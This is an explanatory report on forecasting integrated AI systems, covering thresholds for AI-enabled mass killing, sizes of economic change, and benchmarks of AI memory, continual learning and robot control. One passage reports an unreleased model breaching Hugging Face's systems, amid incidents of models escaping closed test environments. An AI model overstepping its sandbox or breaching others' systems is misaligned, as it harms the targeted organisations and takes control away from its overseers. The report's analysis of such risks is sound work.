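# Predicting what future integrated AI systems could do: mass violence, economic transformation and abilities that current models lack

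## What is being predicted, and what would count as coming true?

An integrated AI system combines language and reasoning with hearing, sight, control of robots and lasting memory, in one neural network or several connected ones. By October 2026 engineers had built each of these parts in some form, though their quality was very uneven, but nobody had combined them into a system that handles the whole range as well as an ordinary competent adult. Governments, AI developers, economists and security researchers therefore have to reason about a system they cannot yet test. Much of their disagreement is about whether it could enable mass killing and whether it could transform the economy.

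An integrated AI system might work as an assistant in a small workshop that repairs pumps. Over the noise of a compressor, the mechanic mentions that the blue one is leaking again. The assistant finds the blue pump on the bench and remembers that it fitted a thinner gasket there three weeks ago because the supplier had run out of the usual kind. It tells her so, then changes the gasket using a wrench and a pair of robot hands. This would be ordinary work for a human apprentice, but a machine has to pick speech out of noise, connect the word "again" with the earlier repair, choose what to do now, and turn a bolt without stripping the thread. If it fails at any of these, the mechanic has to do the job herself.

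This target differs from "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, the term most public forecasts use. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model since superseded, scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. The score includes perception and memory but not manual skills such as using a wrench, so a system could in principle reach 100% and still be useless for hands-on work at a bench.

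### Models, harnesses and training

The core of any such system is a *model*, a very large mathematical function that turns an input (text, an image or sound) into an output, such as the next word of a reply or a command to a motor. Billions of adjustable numbers determine which output each input produces, and *training* sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output missed, and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words or other pieces of data. Later rounds often replace the examples with practice, in which the model attempts a task and the computer scores the result and reinforces whatever led to success. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed, which is one reason lasting memory is difficult.

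The *harness* is the software around the model. It passes in camera images, lets the model run programs or steer a robot arm, and stores notes for the model to read later. The same model can fail in a poor harness and succeed in a good one. *Capability* therefore means what a system can do when someone makes a proper effort to get it to do so. That effort is called *elicitation*, and it includes better prompts, better tools, practice and further training. A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one because the testers may not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

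*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compares it with the number of operations a human brain performs by the age of thirty. He puts the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives a total of roughly 10^24. By his account, the largest training runs passed that figure around 2023 but did not produce a machine with all the abilities of a thirty-year-old, because training methods are still worse than the brain's. The estimate for the brain is rough, but the comparison shows that we can't predict when a missing ability will arrive from training compute alone.

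### A threshold for mass violence

A forecast is of little use if nobody can check whether it came true. The Early Warning Project, a programme of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, ranks countries by their risk of mass killing, so it had to define the term. It counts a mass killing when the deliberate actions of an armed group kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in their own country within a year or less, and the armed group targeted them as members of a specific group. Deliberate actions include forced starvation and the destruction of medical supplies, if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death. The project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* acknowledges that there is no single right definition. It also explains that the project leaves out killings by foreign armies because wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that statistical models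 have little data to use.

AI developers start from a different worry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same sum of money but referred only to "severe harm or death of many individuals", and forecasters could have disagreed over how many people counted as "many". For legal purposes, OpenAI also uses a far lower threshold in the governance framework: a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, from a single incident.

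These definitions classify the same events differently. If a small sect released a pathogen that killed 5,000 strangers in several countries, that would be severe harm in OpenAI's sense, but probably not a mass killing in the museum's, since the sect picked out no particular group. A government that used AI to find and shoot 1,200 members of a minority would meet the museum's definition but not OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". A cyberattack that cost $300 billion and hurt nobody would be severe harm but not violence.

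A second and more important difficulty is that mass killings already happen without advanced AI. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25*, one or two countries on average see a new episode each year. A bare forecast that "mass killing will occur after integrated systems arrive" is therefore nearly certain to come true and would teach us nothing. The forecast also needs a test of whether AI caused the killing. OpenAI has such a test among its criteria for tracking a capability closely, which require that the harm be "net new". This means that with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, the harm would be impossible at that scale, impossible at that cost, or impossible for that actor.

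Together, these criteria give a forecast that someone could score. By a stated date, people or machines will have deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians within twelve months, and the evidence will show that they could not have done it at that scale or cost without an AI system. The number, the time limit and the requirement that the killing be deliberate come from the museum's definition. The forecast must drop that definition's restrictions to one country and one targeted group, because they would exclude the sect's pathogen. "Thousands" can serve as a second, higher threshold. Whether the killers needed AI will still be the hard part to judge, since it depends on what they would have managed without it.

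Anyone who borrows OpenAI's wording should also note its date, April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.

### Three sizes of economic change

People use "transform the economy" for changes that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, as Erdil reports it, that AI would raise economic output by a total of 0.7% over ten years. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites several much higher mainstream estimates, near 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth each year, which compounds to about 16% over a decade. Both are modest gains in that economies have absorbed changes of this size before.

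A modest gain is also hard to recognise when it comes. Syverson (2026) puts American productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, faster than in the 2010s. He concludes that AI may be responsible, but that the timing is evidence against it being the sole initial cause, because growth accelerated while AI investment was still small and just when job changes and the founding of new firms had picked up after the pandemic. Acemoglu's gain, spread over ten years, would be too small to detect in figures like these. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year would be noticeable, but economists would still dispute its cause.

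The next larger change is usually compared to the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that is vivid but impossible to check. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set out nine large questions about AI of this importance in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call AI transformative if it raises growth in total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, or roughly what better methods add after accounting for extra workers and machines. If the historical average is 1% a year, to take a round number, the threshold is 3% to 5% a year. After ten years, productivity would be 34% to 63% higher, compared with 10% higher at the old rate.

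*Explosive growth* usually means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Explosive growth would add about as much in a single year as Anthropic's "extreme change" scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Any of these forecasts needs to specify a duration as well as a rate, such as a five-year average, because one good year after a recession can look like a boom.

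### Three meanings of "enable"

An AI system could be involved in mass violence in three ways. Suppose a militia commander wants to empty a valley of its inhabitants. The system *advises* if he asks it how to do this and armed men carry it out. It is an *instrument* if he gives it the order and it directs armed machines to carry it out. It *acts by itself* if nobody gives such an order and it kills people while pursuing some other goal.

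OpenAI's thresholds cover both what a model might help someone do and what it might do on its own, and the biological ones show the range between the two. A model reaches the "High" level if its advice meaningfully helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. A model connected to laboratory equipment can reach the "Critical" level by completing the whole cycle of making such a biological threat without human intervention. Even then, a human may have chosen the goal, so the model could still be an instrument. For a system that acts by itself, the governance framework avoids any debate about machine intentions by referring to conduct that "would constitute a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had done it.

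A small case of unprompted harm has already occurred. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, amid a run of incidents in which models from leading developers escaped their closed environments during testing. This differs from the usual scenario, in which a malicious user picks up a dangerous tool. Nobody died, and the damage was far below any threshold above.

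Each meaning requires different evidence. To judge a system's advice, researchers can compare what people achieve with and without it. For a system used as an instrument, they need to know whether it works reliably in the physical world, who commands it, and whether anyone else has to cooperate. For a system that acts by itself, they need to know what goals it pursues and whether people can still shut it down. A study that finds little danger in advice therefore doesn't show whether armed machines are dangerous.

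### From ability to effect

Several steps lie between an ability and an effect in the world, and a forecast can fail at each of them. The ability has to exist. Someone has to combine it with the other abilities that the task requires. A person or group with the intent has to get access. They then have to avoid being stopped, and the effect has to reach the threshold. The following numbers are invented and cover one would-be attacker and one kind of attack.

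| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists by 2035 | 80% | 80% |
| Someone joins it to the other abilities needed | 70% | 56% |
| The attacker has the intent and gets access | 30% | 17% |
| Safeguards, police and other defences fail | 10% | 1.7% |
| At least 1,000 people die | 50% | 0.8% |

The forecast here gives an 80% chance that the model will be able to do it, but only a 0.84% chance that it will happen. If a forecaster became certain of the ability, the second figure would rise only to 1.05%. If they instead came to think that the defences fail half the time, and changed nothing else, it would rise to 4.2%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the model can therefore differ by a factor of five on the probability of the deaths.

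Multiplying the chances in this way can easily be falsely reassuring, though. Each number has to be the chance of a step *given* that the earlier ones have happened, because the steps are not independent. A system good enough to plan an attack may also be good at getting round the defences, in which case a 10% estimate based on today's attackers would be too low. The last line also covers only a single attacker. If a hundred attackers each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. And if the system acts by itself, the step about intent and access changes, since no malicious person is needed.

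In *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. This is strong evidence, but only about the first step, whether the model has the ability. The condition about tools and access belongs to the steps after it, and OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop the sequence at a later point. Some such announcements are weaker evidence even about ability, because OpenAI says it has at times treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

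The same steps lead to economic growth, but with firms in place of attackers, and the obstacles are cost, regulation and slow adoption instead of police. For example, in Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could automate. He then applies a finding from computer vision research that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks where it is possible, which reduces the share from 20% to 4.6%. With a cost saving of about 15% on each of the remaining tasks, the gain for the whole economy is less than 1%.

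Mass violence requires only one success, while economic transformation requires success in most industries at once. A single firm that automates everything would barely change national output. Obstacles that stop 99 users in 100 would therefore keep growth close to its old path, but might do little against a weapon that one determined group can use.

Erdil does not dispute Acemoglu's arithmetic. He calls the result a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", meaning improved versions of current language models. He objects to the 20% because it describes what such models can do now, while the forecast covers ten years. He expects systems within that time to perform many tasks that current ones cannot perform at all.

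## How well do current systems hear, see and remember?

A forecast like Erdil's depends on which abilities AI systems still lack. By late 2026 they heard and saw far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and the main assistants could carry notes from one conversation to the next. They were still bad at learning from their own work and keeping what they had learned.

### Hearing and sight

The 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 is a sum of very uneven parts. Of their ten domains, each worth ten points, these matter most to an assistant in a workshop:

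| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from sight and hearing. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and later systems would probably score at least as high as GPT-5.

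The hearing points cover transcribing speech, speaking in a natural voice and holding a conversation without long delays or constant interruptions. They also cover keeping a beat and judging simple music, which a mechanic would not need, but no item is specifically about speech over background noise. The sight points are closer to her needs and include recognising everyday objects, noticing what is missing from an object, describing short clips and reasoning about shapes.

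Answering basic questions about a long video, such as a film, counts as a test of working memory. It is hard partly because video takes up so many *tokens*, the small units in which models process text, pictures and sound. If a system looks at one frame a second and each frame takes up 250 tokens, an hour of video comes to 900,000 tokens and an eight-hour shift to 7.2 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the largest *context window*, the amount a model can take in at one time, at 1 to 2 million tokens. The assistant would therefore have to discard most of what the camera records, possibly including the minute in which it fitted the thinner gasket.

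The equal weighting rewards breadth, but it makes the total a poor guide to usefulness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term storage would score 90%, yet the mechanic would still have to explain her workshop to it again every morning. Multiplying the domain scores would understate usefulness, since GPT-5 would get zero overall even though people plainly get useful work out of it. How much a gap matters depends on the job. Lasting memory is essential for an apprentice but not for a translator of short letters. For forecasting, the separate scores are more useful than the total.

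GPT-5's zero for storage may also look odd, because assistants already had a kind of memory when the paper came out in October 2025. According to VICE's *Claude Can Remember You Now*, Anthropic had given Claude memory across conversations on its team and enterprise plans in September and was then extending it to individual subscribers, while ChatGPT offered some memory even to free users. People often complained that AI systems forgot them when they closed the window, but that is no longer simply true. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to measure a system's underlying ability to acquire new information and keep it stably, not its ways of making up for lacking that ability, which arguably include saved notes.

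### Why models do not learn on the job

Transformer explains that a model's *weights*, its adjustable numbers, stay fixed after release. If a user points out a mistake, the model may do better for the rest of the conversation because the correction is in the context window, but the next conversation starts without it.

The usual remedy is a memory file, where the harness keeps notes and later puts some of them back into the context window. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. When a single conversation gets too long for the window, many systems also use *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary. Neither method updates the model's weights.

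*Catastrophic forgetting* makes it hard to update a model by training it a little more after each day's work. Training on something new can wipe out what the network learned before, as researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A toy model with two weights shows how. Its output for an old question is the sum of both weights, and training has set each weight to 1 to give the right answer, 2. Its output for a new question is the first weight alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question raises the first weight to 3, which changes the model's answer to the old question from 2 to 4.

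There are two ways to avoid this forgetting. If the computer trains on both questions together, it can reach weights of 3 and −1, which get both right. This is why developers mix old data with new when they update a model. They can also leave the old weights alone and add a third, used only for the new question. Setting it to 2 gives 1 + 2 = 3 for the new question and leaves the old answer unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that trains small extra layers on top of a frozen model, takes the second approach. Transformer compares the extra layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. There is also some evidence that larger language models forget more than small ones, so developers can't count on size to solve the problem.

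### How much does experience help?

A good score on a series of tasks does not show that a system learned anything from them, since it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start for every task. They express the difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

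$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six domains, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with an obscure layout. For example, prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. A system that works out the layout early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

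Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain across all six domains, 25.4%, with no special memory software and the whole history left in its context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Systems often kept using an early wrong conclusion even after feedback contradicted it.

This result reflects badly on memory software, but its scope is limited. Keeping everything is practical for 40 questions but impossible for a year of work in a repair shop. Developers have since replaced the models that Asawa and colleagues used. Every system in the comparison kept its weights fixed, so it did not test whether weight updates would have done better.

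Notes can fail even when they are accurate, because the system has to find the right one. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes software that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before it saw the next task. The right rule was among the six on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Out-of-date notes can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, a system that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. In the workshop, the note about the thinner gasket becomes misleading as soon as the supplier has the usual kind again.

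### Correcting the notes between jobs

Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Anthropic's answer is to have the model use idle time to reread its notes alongside the full logs of its past sessions, correct mistakes and reorganise the files. This process, which the company calls "dreaming", does not change the model's weights. Anthropic had already released it to developers as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Dreaming can cover the sessions of several agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through a harness, whereas compaction covers only one conversation with one agent (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

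Anthropic first studied note-taking itself, using the database task from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives average scores of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.833 and 0.644 for the smaller Sonnet 5.5. If 1 is the maximum, memory closed a little over half of the gap between each model's score without it and a perfect score. That is a large effect, though on only one of the six tasks. Earlier models used memory less well. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses it had not checked, and that Opus 5 was the first to test its rules before recording them. Telling models to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory, so better notes seem to come partly from better judgement about what to write.

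The most quoted result is from the video game *Pokémon Red*, where players earn badges by beating gym leaders. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* reports that after about 10,000 steps the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, totaling close to a million characters, and won one badge. At one point it spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had written ten files totaling about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or position, and recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out.

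Anthropic's comparison shows that the two models keep very different notes, but it is much weaker evidence that short notes help win badges. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic compared a single run of each model. Fable 5 is also the newer and stronger model, and might well have won more badges even without notes.

Another episode from the same game is better evidence, because the model stayed the same. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It had wrongly noted that the building where players heal their Pokémon was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it thought it had already crossed the cave. In the run with this note, Claude fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on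 the same folder of notes. The model compared the note with the session log and corrected the mistake, and in a new run it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This compares only two runs, but a single wrong line in the notes could plausibly have caused the first run's failure.

For a test closer to office work, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents built and revised a set of linked reference pages. On 25 test questions, answers based only on these pages went from meeting 13% of the marking criteria to 48%, Qubit reports. An ordinary search tool did better, at 53%, and the pages and search together reached 61%. With only 25 questions, the eight-point gain over search alone could easily shrink on a larger test. A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026),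 adds that the pages gave no clear benefit on a task where finding one document was mostly enough. Building the pages also takes computing power, which is worthwhile only if they are useful enough in later work.

### Moving experience into the weights

Google's researchers have tried to change the model itself. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes their method in detail, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced it to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

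An ordinary language model has two kinds of memory. One handles the current context and retains nothing afterwards, and the other holds what the model learned in training and never changes. Behrouz and colleagues replace the second with a chain of blocks that change at different speeds. One block might change ten times for every change in the next. The fast blocks store recent experience but soon overwrite it. Before that happens, the model "sleeps", which means it stops taking in new material and moves what it has learned into a slower block.

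1. The computer works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes the old ones.
3. It treats the model from before the update as a teacher and the enlarged model as a student. It trains only the new weights, using text that the two versions generate, until the student's predictions come close to the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's passages with similar words or the same meaning.
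4. It applies the postponed update and clears the temporary weights in the fast block, which frees them for new experience.
5. The model then "dreams", which here means writing practice material about what it has recently learned, with unrelated knowledge mixed in at random. The computer selects some of this material, trains a separate copy of the model on each piece, and rewards the model for the pieces that improved the copy's score on a test task.

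Like the third weight in the toy example, step 2 lets the model store new knowledge without displacing the old. The room for new memories is large but finite, because the paper suggests building spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. Step 5 needs a test task with a score. A workshop doesn't come with one, so someone would have to decide what counts as a good repair and how to measure it.

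Behrouz and colleagues tested steps 1 to 4 separately, on Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. In one set of tests, the model learned to sort short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into categories that arrived in batches. The version with sleep was the most accurate on all three collections of texts, ahead of a model that relied on its context window, a method that protects the most important old weights, and the team's own earlier design without the sleep stage. On questions about long documents, more stages of consolidation improved the answers.

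These results support the mechanism, since the sleep stage beat the same design without it, but they are weak evidence about whether it would work in a leading model. Transformer gives an estimate of about a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, more than a hundred times as many as the larger Llama model has, and forgetting may get worse with size. Sorting bank questions is also much simpler than learning a trade. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, said the team's earlier design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He objected that people still had to feed it neatly packaged data, whereas humans can learn from messy everyday experience without help. The sleep stage does not obviously answer that objection, because someone still has to supply the batches and the test tasks.

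### Are better notes enough?

*Continual learning* means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience after training has ended, without losing old ones. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers are too drawn to the problem, and expects that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI would transform society even without continual learning. The publication Transformer reports these views, along with a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Whether he was right depends largely on whether a system that saves notes for later use counts as learning continually.

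The case for notes has become stronger since then. Newer models write better notes, and Claude's scores on the database task show that a model with fixed weights can get much better at a job while doing it. Notes are also more practical than weights because a person can read them, correct a wrong line and delete what the system should not keep, and many copies of an assistant can use the same file on the same day.

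The main argument for weight updates is that some skills can't be written down. An experienced mechanic can feel when a bolt is about to strip its thread, but a beginner who follows her written advice to "stop before it gets too tight" will still strip some bolts, however often he rereads it. Such *tacit knowledge* matters most for robots, but office work also requires it, for example to recognize which of a client's complaints is the serious one. Skills stored in the weights also take up no room in the context window, whereas notes do every time the model reads them.

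Neither side has tested this point. Anthropic's successes involve facts that can be written in a sentence, such as where a building stands or how a database stores prices. Google's tests involve categories and documents. A fair experiment would give two copies of one model the same long series of jobs, including some that depend on tacit skill. One copy would keep notes and the other would update its weights, and at the end the experimenters would check what each had forgotten. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark accepts any method of learning, so someone could run part of this experiment now, although all the benchmark's tasks take place on a computer.

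On present evidence, notes are probably enough for an assistant to remember which gasket it fitted, as long as something checks them against the record, but probably not for it to learn how a bolt should feel. A developer can still add a missing skill without a model that learns by itself, by collecting records from thousands of workshops, mixing them with old training data and releasing an improved model every few months. All the assistants would then improve, even though none would learn on the job. A forecast of large economic effects therefore doesn't have to assume continual learning if the work changes slowly and the developer can get the records. Continual learning is harder to do without where each workplace has its own tricks, or where customers refuse to share their data.

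Whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in its weights also affects how far anyone can trust a test of what it can do. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Notes raise a milder version of the problem, since an agent with six months of notes may do things it could not do when it was tested. But testers can read the notes, or remove them and start again. If the change is in the weights, there are no notes to read, and testers would have to repeat their tests as the model changes.

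## How well can current AI control robots?

By late November 2026, AI systems could control robots well enough to cross an unfamiliar room, sort objects on a table and, with the right training, make a bed in an unfamiliar home two times out of three. Most were much slower than people, and success at one task didn't reliably predict success at another.

### Two routes from an instruction to a movement

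A *robot foundation model* is a network trained on many robot tasks or videos that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers call models that do this *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. One example is *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure. Its slow part uses images and language to work out what an instruction means in the current scene, then passes a numerical summary to its fast part, which turns the summary into joint movements and corrects them 200 times a second. The robot can take a moment to understand "put the mug away", but it has to react within milliseconds if the mug slips. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a third network for balance, which the company trained in simulation and which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

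The other route uses a general language model not built for robots. The model may choose from a list of ready-made skills such as "grasp" and "place", or write a complete program that runs without it. It can also control the robot throughout, ordering a movement, checking the result through the cameras and selecting the next step. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple tested this last approach in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026). A language model has much broader knowledge than a VLA, but the arm stands still while the model computes its next command.

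### What robots learn from video

Many VLAs learn first from still pictures paired with text, which show what a cup looks like but not how it falls. They then have to learn about motion from recordings of robots at work, which are scarce and expensive. mimic robotics, a company that automates factory work, starts instead from a model that generates video. To continue a clip of a hand letting go of a cup, such a model has to predict how the cup falls. An extra network, the *action decoder*, then turns the predicted video into robot movements. In a press release, the company says it can teach some tasks with 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. This is the best case, and harder tasks take longer.

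Comparisons between the two designs have given mixed results. In Apple's trials on a real arm, the video-based FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 of 108 attempts, while π0.5, a well-known VLA, succeeded in 30. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the best VLA on the public leaderboard scored 49.2% and the best video-based model scored 42.9%.

Figure ran a cleaner test of how much training on video helps in September 2026. It trained two copies of one network on the same examples of three household chores. One copy started from random weights, while the other had already learned from Index, a huge collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Robots then tried the chores in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never entered, with unfamiliar toys and bedding.

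Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules of a test in which a humanoid robot made beds, folded towels and tidied toys. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each, and fold towels so that the corners met within an inch. Trials earned no partial credit and counted as failures if anyone stepped in for safety. Helix 2.5, the model that used Index, completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The copy without Index completed 9%, or 8.3% according to Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026) gives Helix 2.5's success rates by task as 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys.

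The score for toys is low partly because the chance of a mistake grows with each toy. A robot that handles each toy correctly 94% of the time will clear a room of 14 toys only about 42% of the time. Long jobs therefore require very high reliability at each step, which is also why a repair with twenty small steps is harder than any one of them.

The trials took place in homes that were new to the robots, but the robots had already been trained for the three chores elsewhere, as Market Business News points out. The trials therefore do not show that Helix 2.5 could manage a fourth chore. They suggest that installing a robot may become cheaper. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the previous version needed data from the place where it would work, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much adaptation data and none from the test homes. The graders did not know which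 model they were judging, but the figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review.

### Language models at the controls

In late 2025, language models were still poor at controlling robots. DIGITIMES describes a test in which a robot had to find a package of butter and deliver it to a person who had moved. The best models scored around 40%, compared with 95% for humans.

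A year later, Bagherieh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a single robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, three cameras and no examples of the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks. One task was to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

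The comparison with the two robot models, which succeeded 49 and 30 times, slightly favours the language model. It could restart the arm after a collision had stopped it, whereas the same kind of error ended the other models' trials. Without restarts, it succeeded 94 times, still a large lead. Apple also chose the tasks, and several depended on reasoning or memory. Both robot models failed every time at covering coloured cubes with cups and then uncovering the yellow one. On the simpler task of putting a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl, FLUX 3 Action and Claude both succeeded in all nine trials, but FLUX 3 Action took 20 seconds and Claude took 94.

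A humanoid body is much harder to control. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which nine language models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could carry over only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The scores include credit for partial progress, and Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

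Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test that didn't involve moving a package. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Roboticists use the name Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which things that are easy for people are hard for machines.

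Much of the models' difficulty was in controlling the robot's hands. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test with a dish that the models knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models had these problems even though a separate controller kept the robot upright. Apple's 96% was for an arm on a fixed base with a simple gripper, and these results give little reason to expect it from a walking robot with fingers.

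General improvements in language models have carried over to robots. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 35.2% of the RoboLab-120 trials and Opus 5.5 completed 82.8%. After an experiment in which Claude programmed a robot dog, Anthropic wrote that such progress did not come from a concerted effort to make its models better at robotics. A forecaster who watches only robotics companies could therefore miss an important source of progress.

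### Can a robot's skill be written down?

In a study from Apple, Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise 42 simulated tasks with two robot arms and keep a folder of notes and code. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, with no change to its weights. This is some evidence that notes can hold practical skill, which was an open question in the debate about memory.

One task was to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. The instructions did not mention that the tile had to be the right way up. After one practice attempt failed and another succeeded, the model compared the last camera image from each, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed one, and wrote down which end of the tile was the top. A round later it added a rule about when to open the gripper, and from then on every practice attempt succeeded.

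The 84.1% was achieved under favorable conditions, since the researchers ran the practice five times for each task and tested the notes from the most successful run. When the model tried each task once, in sequence, and kept only general lessons, it reached 57.6%. The notes also helped other models. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the notes from Opus.

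Notes can therefore hold more practical skill than one might expect, including working code for a movement. But the lessons from the mahjong task were about positions and timing, which a camera can show, and the task involved nothing like feeling by touch that a screw thread is about to strip.

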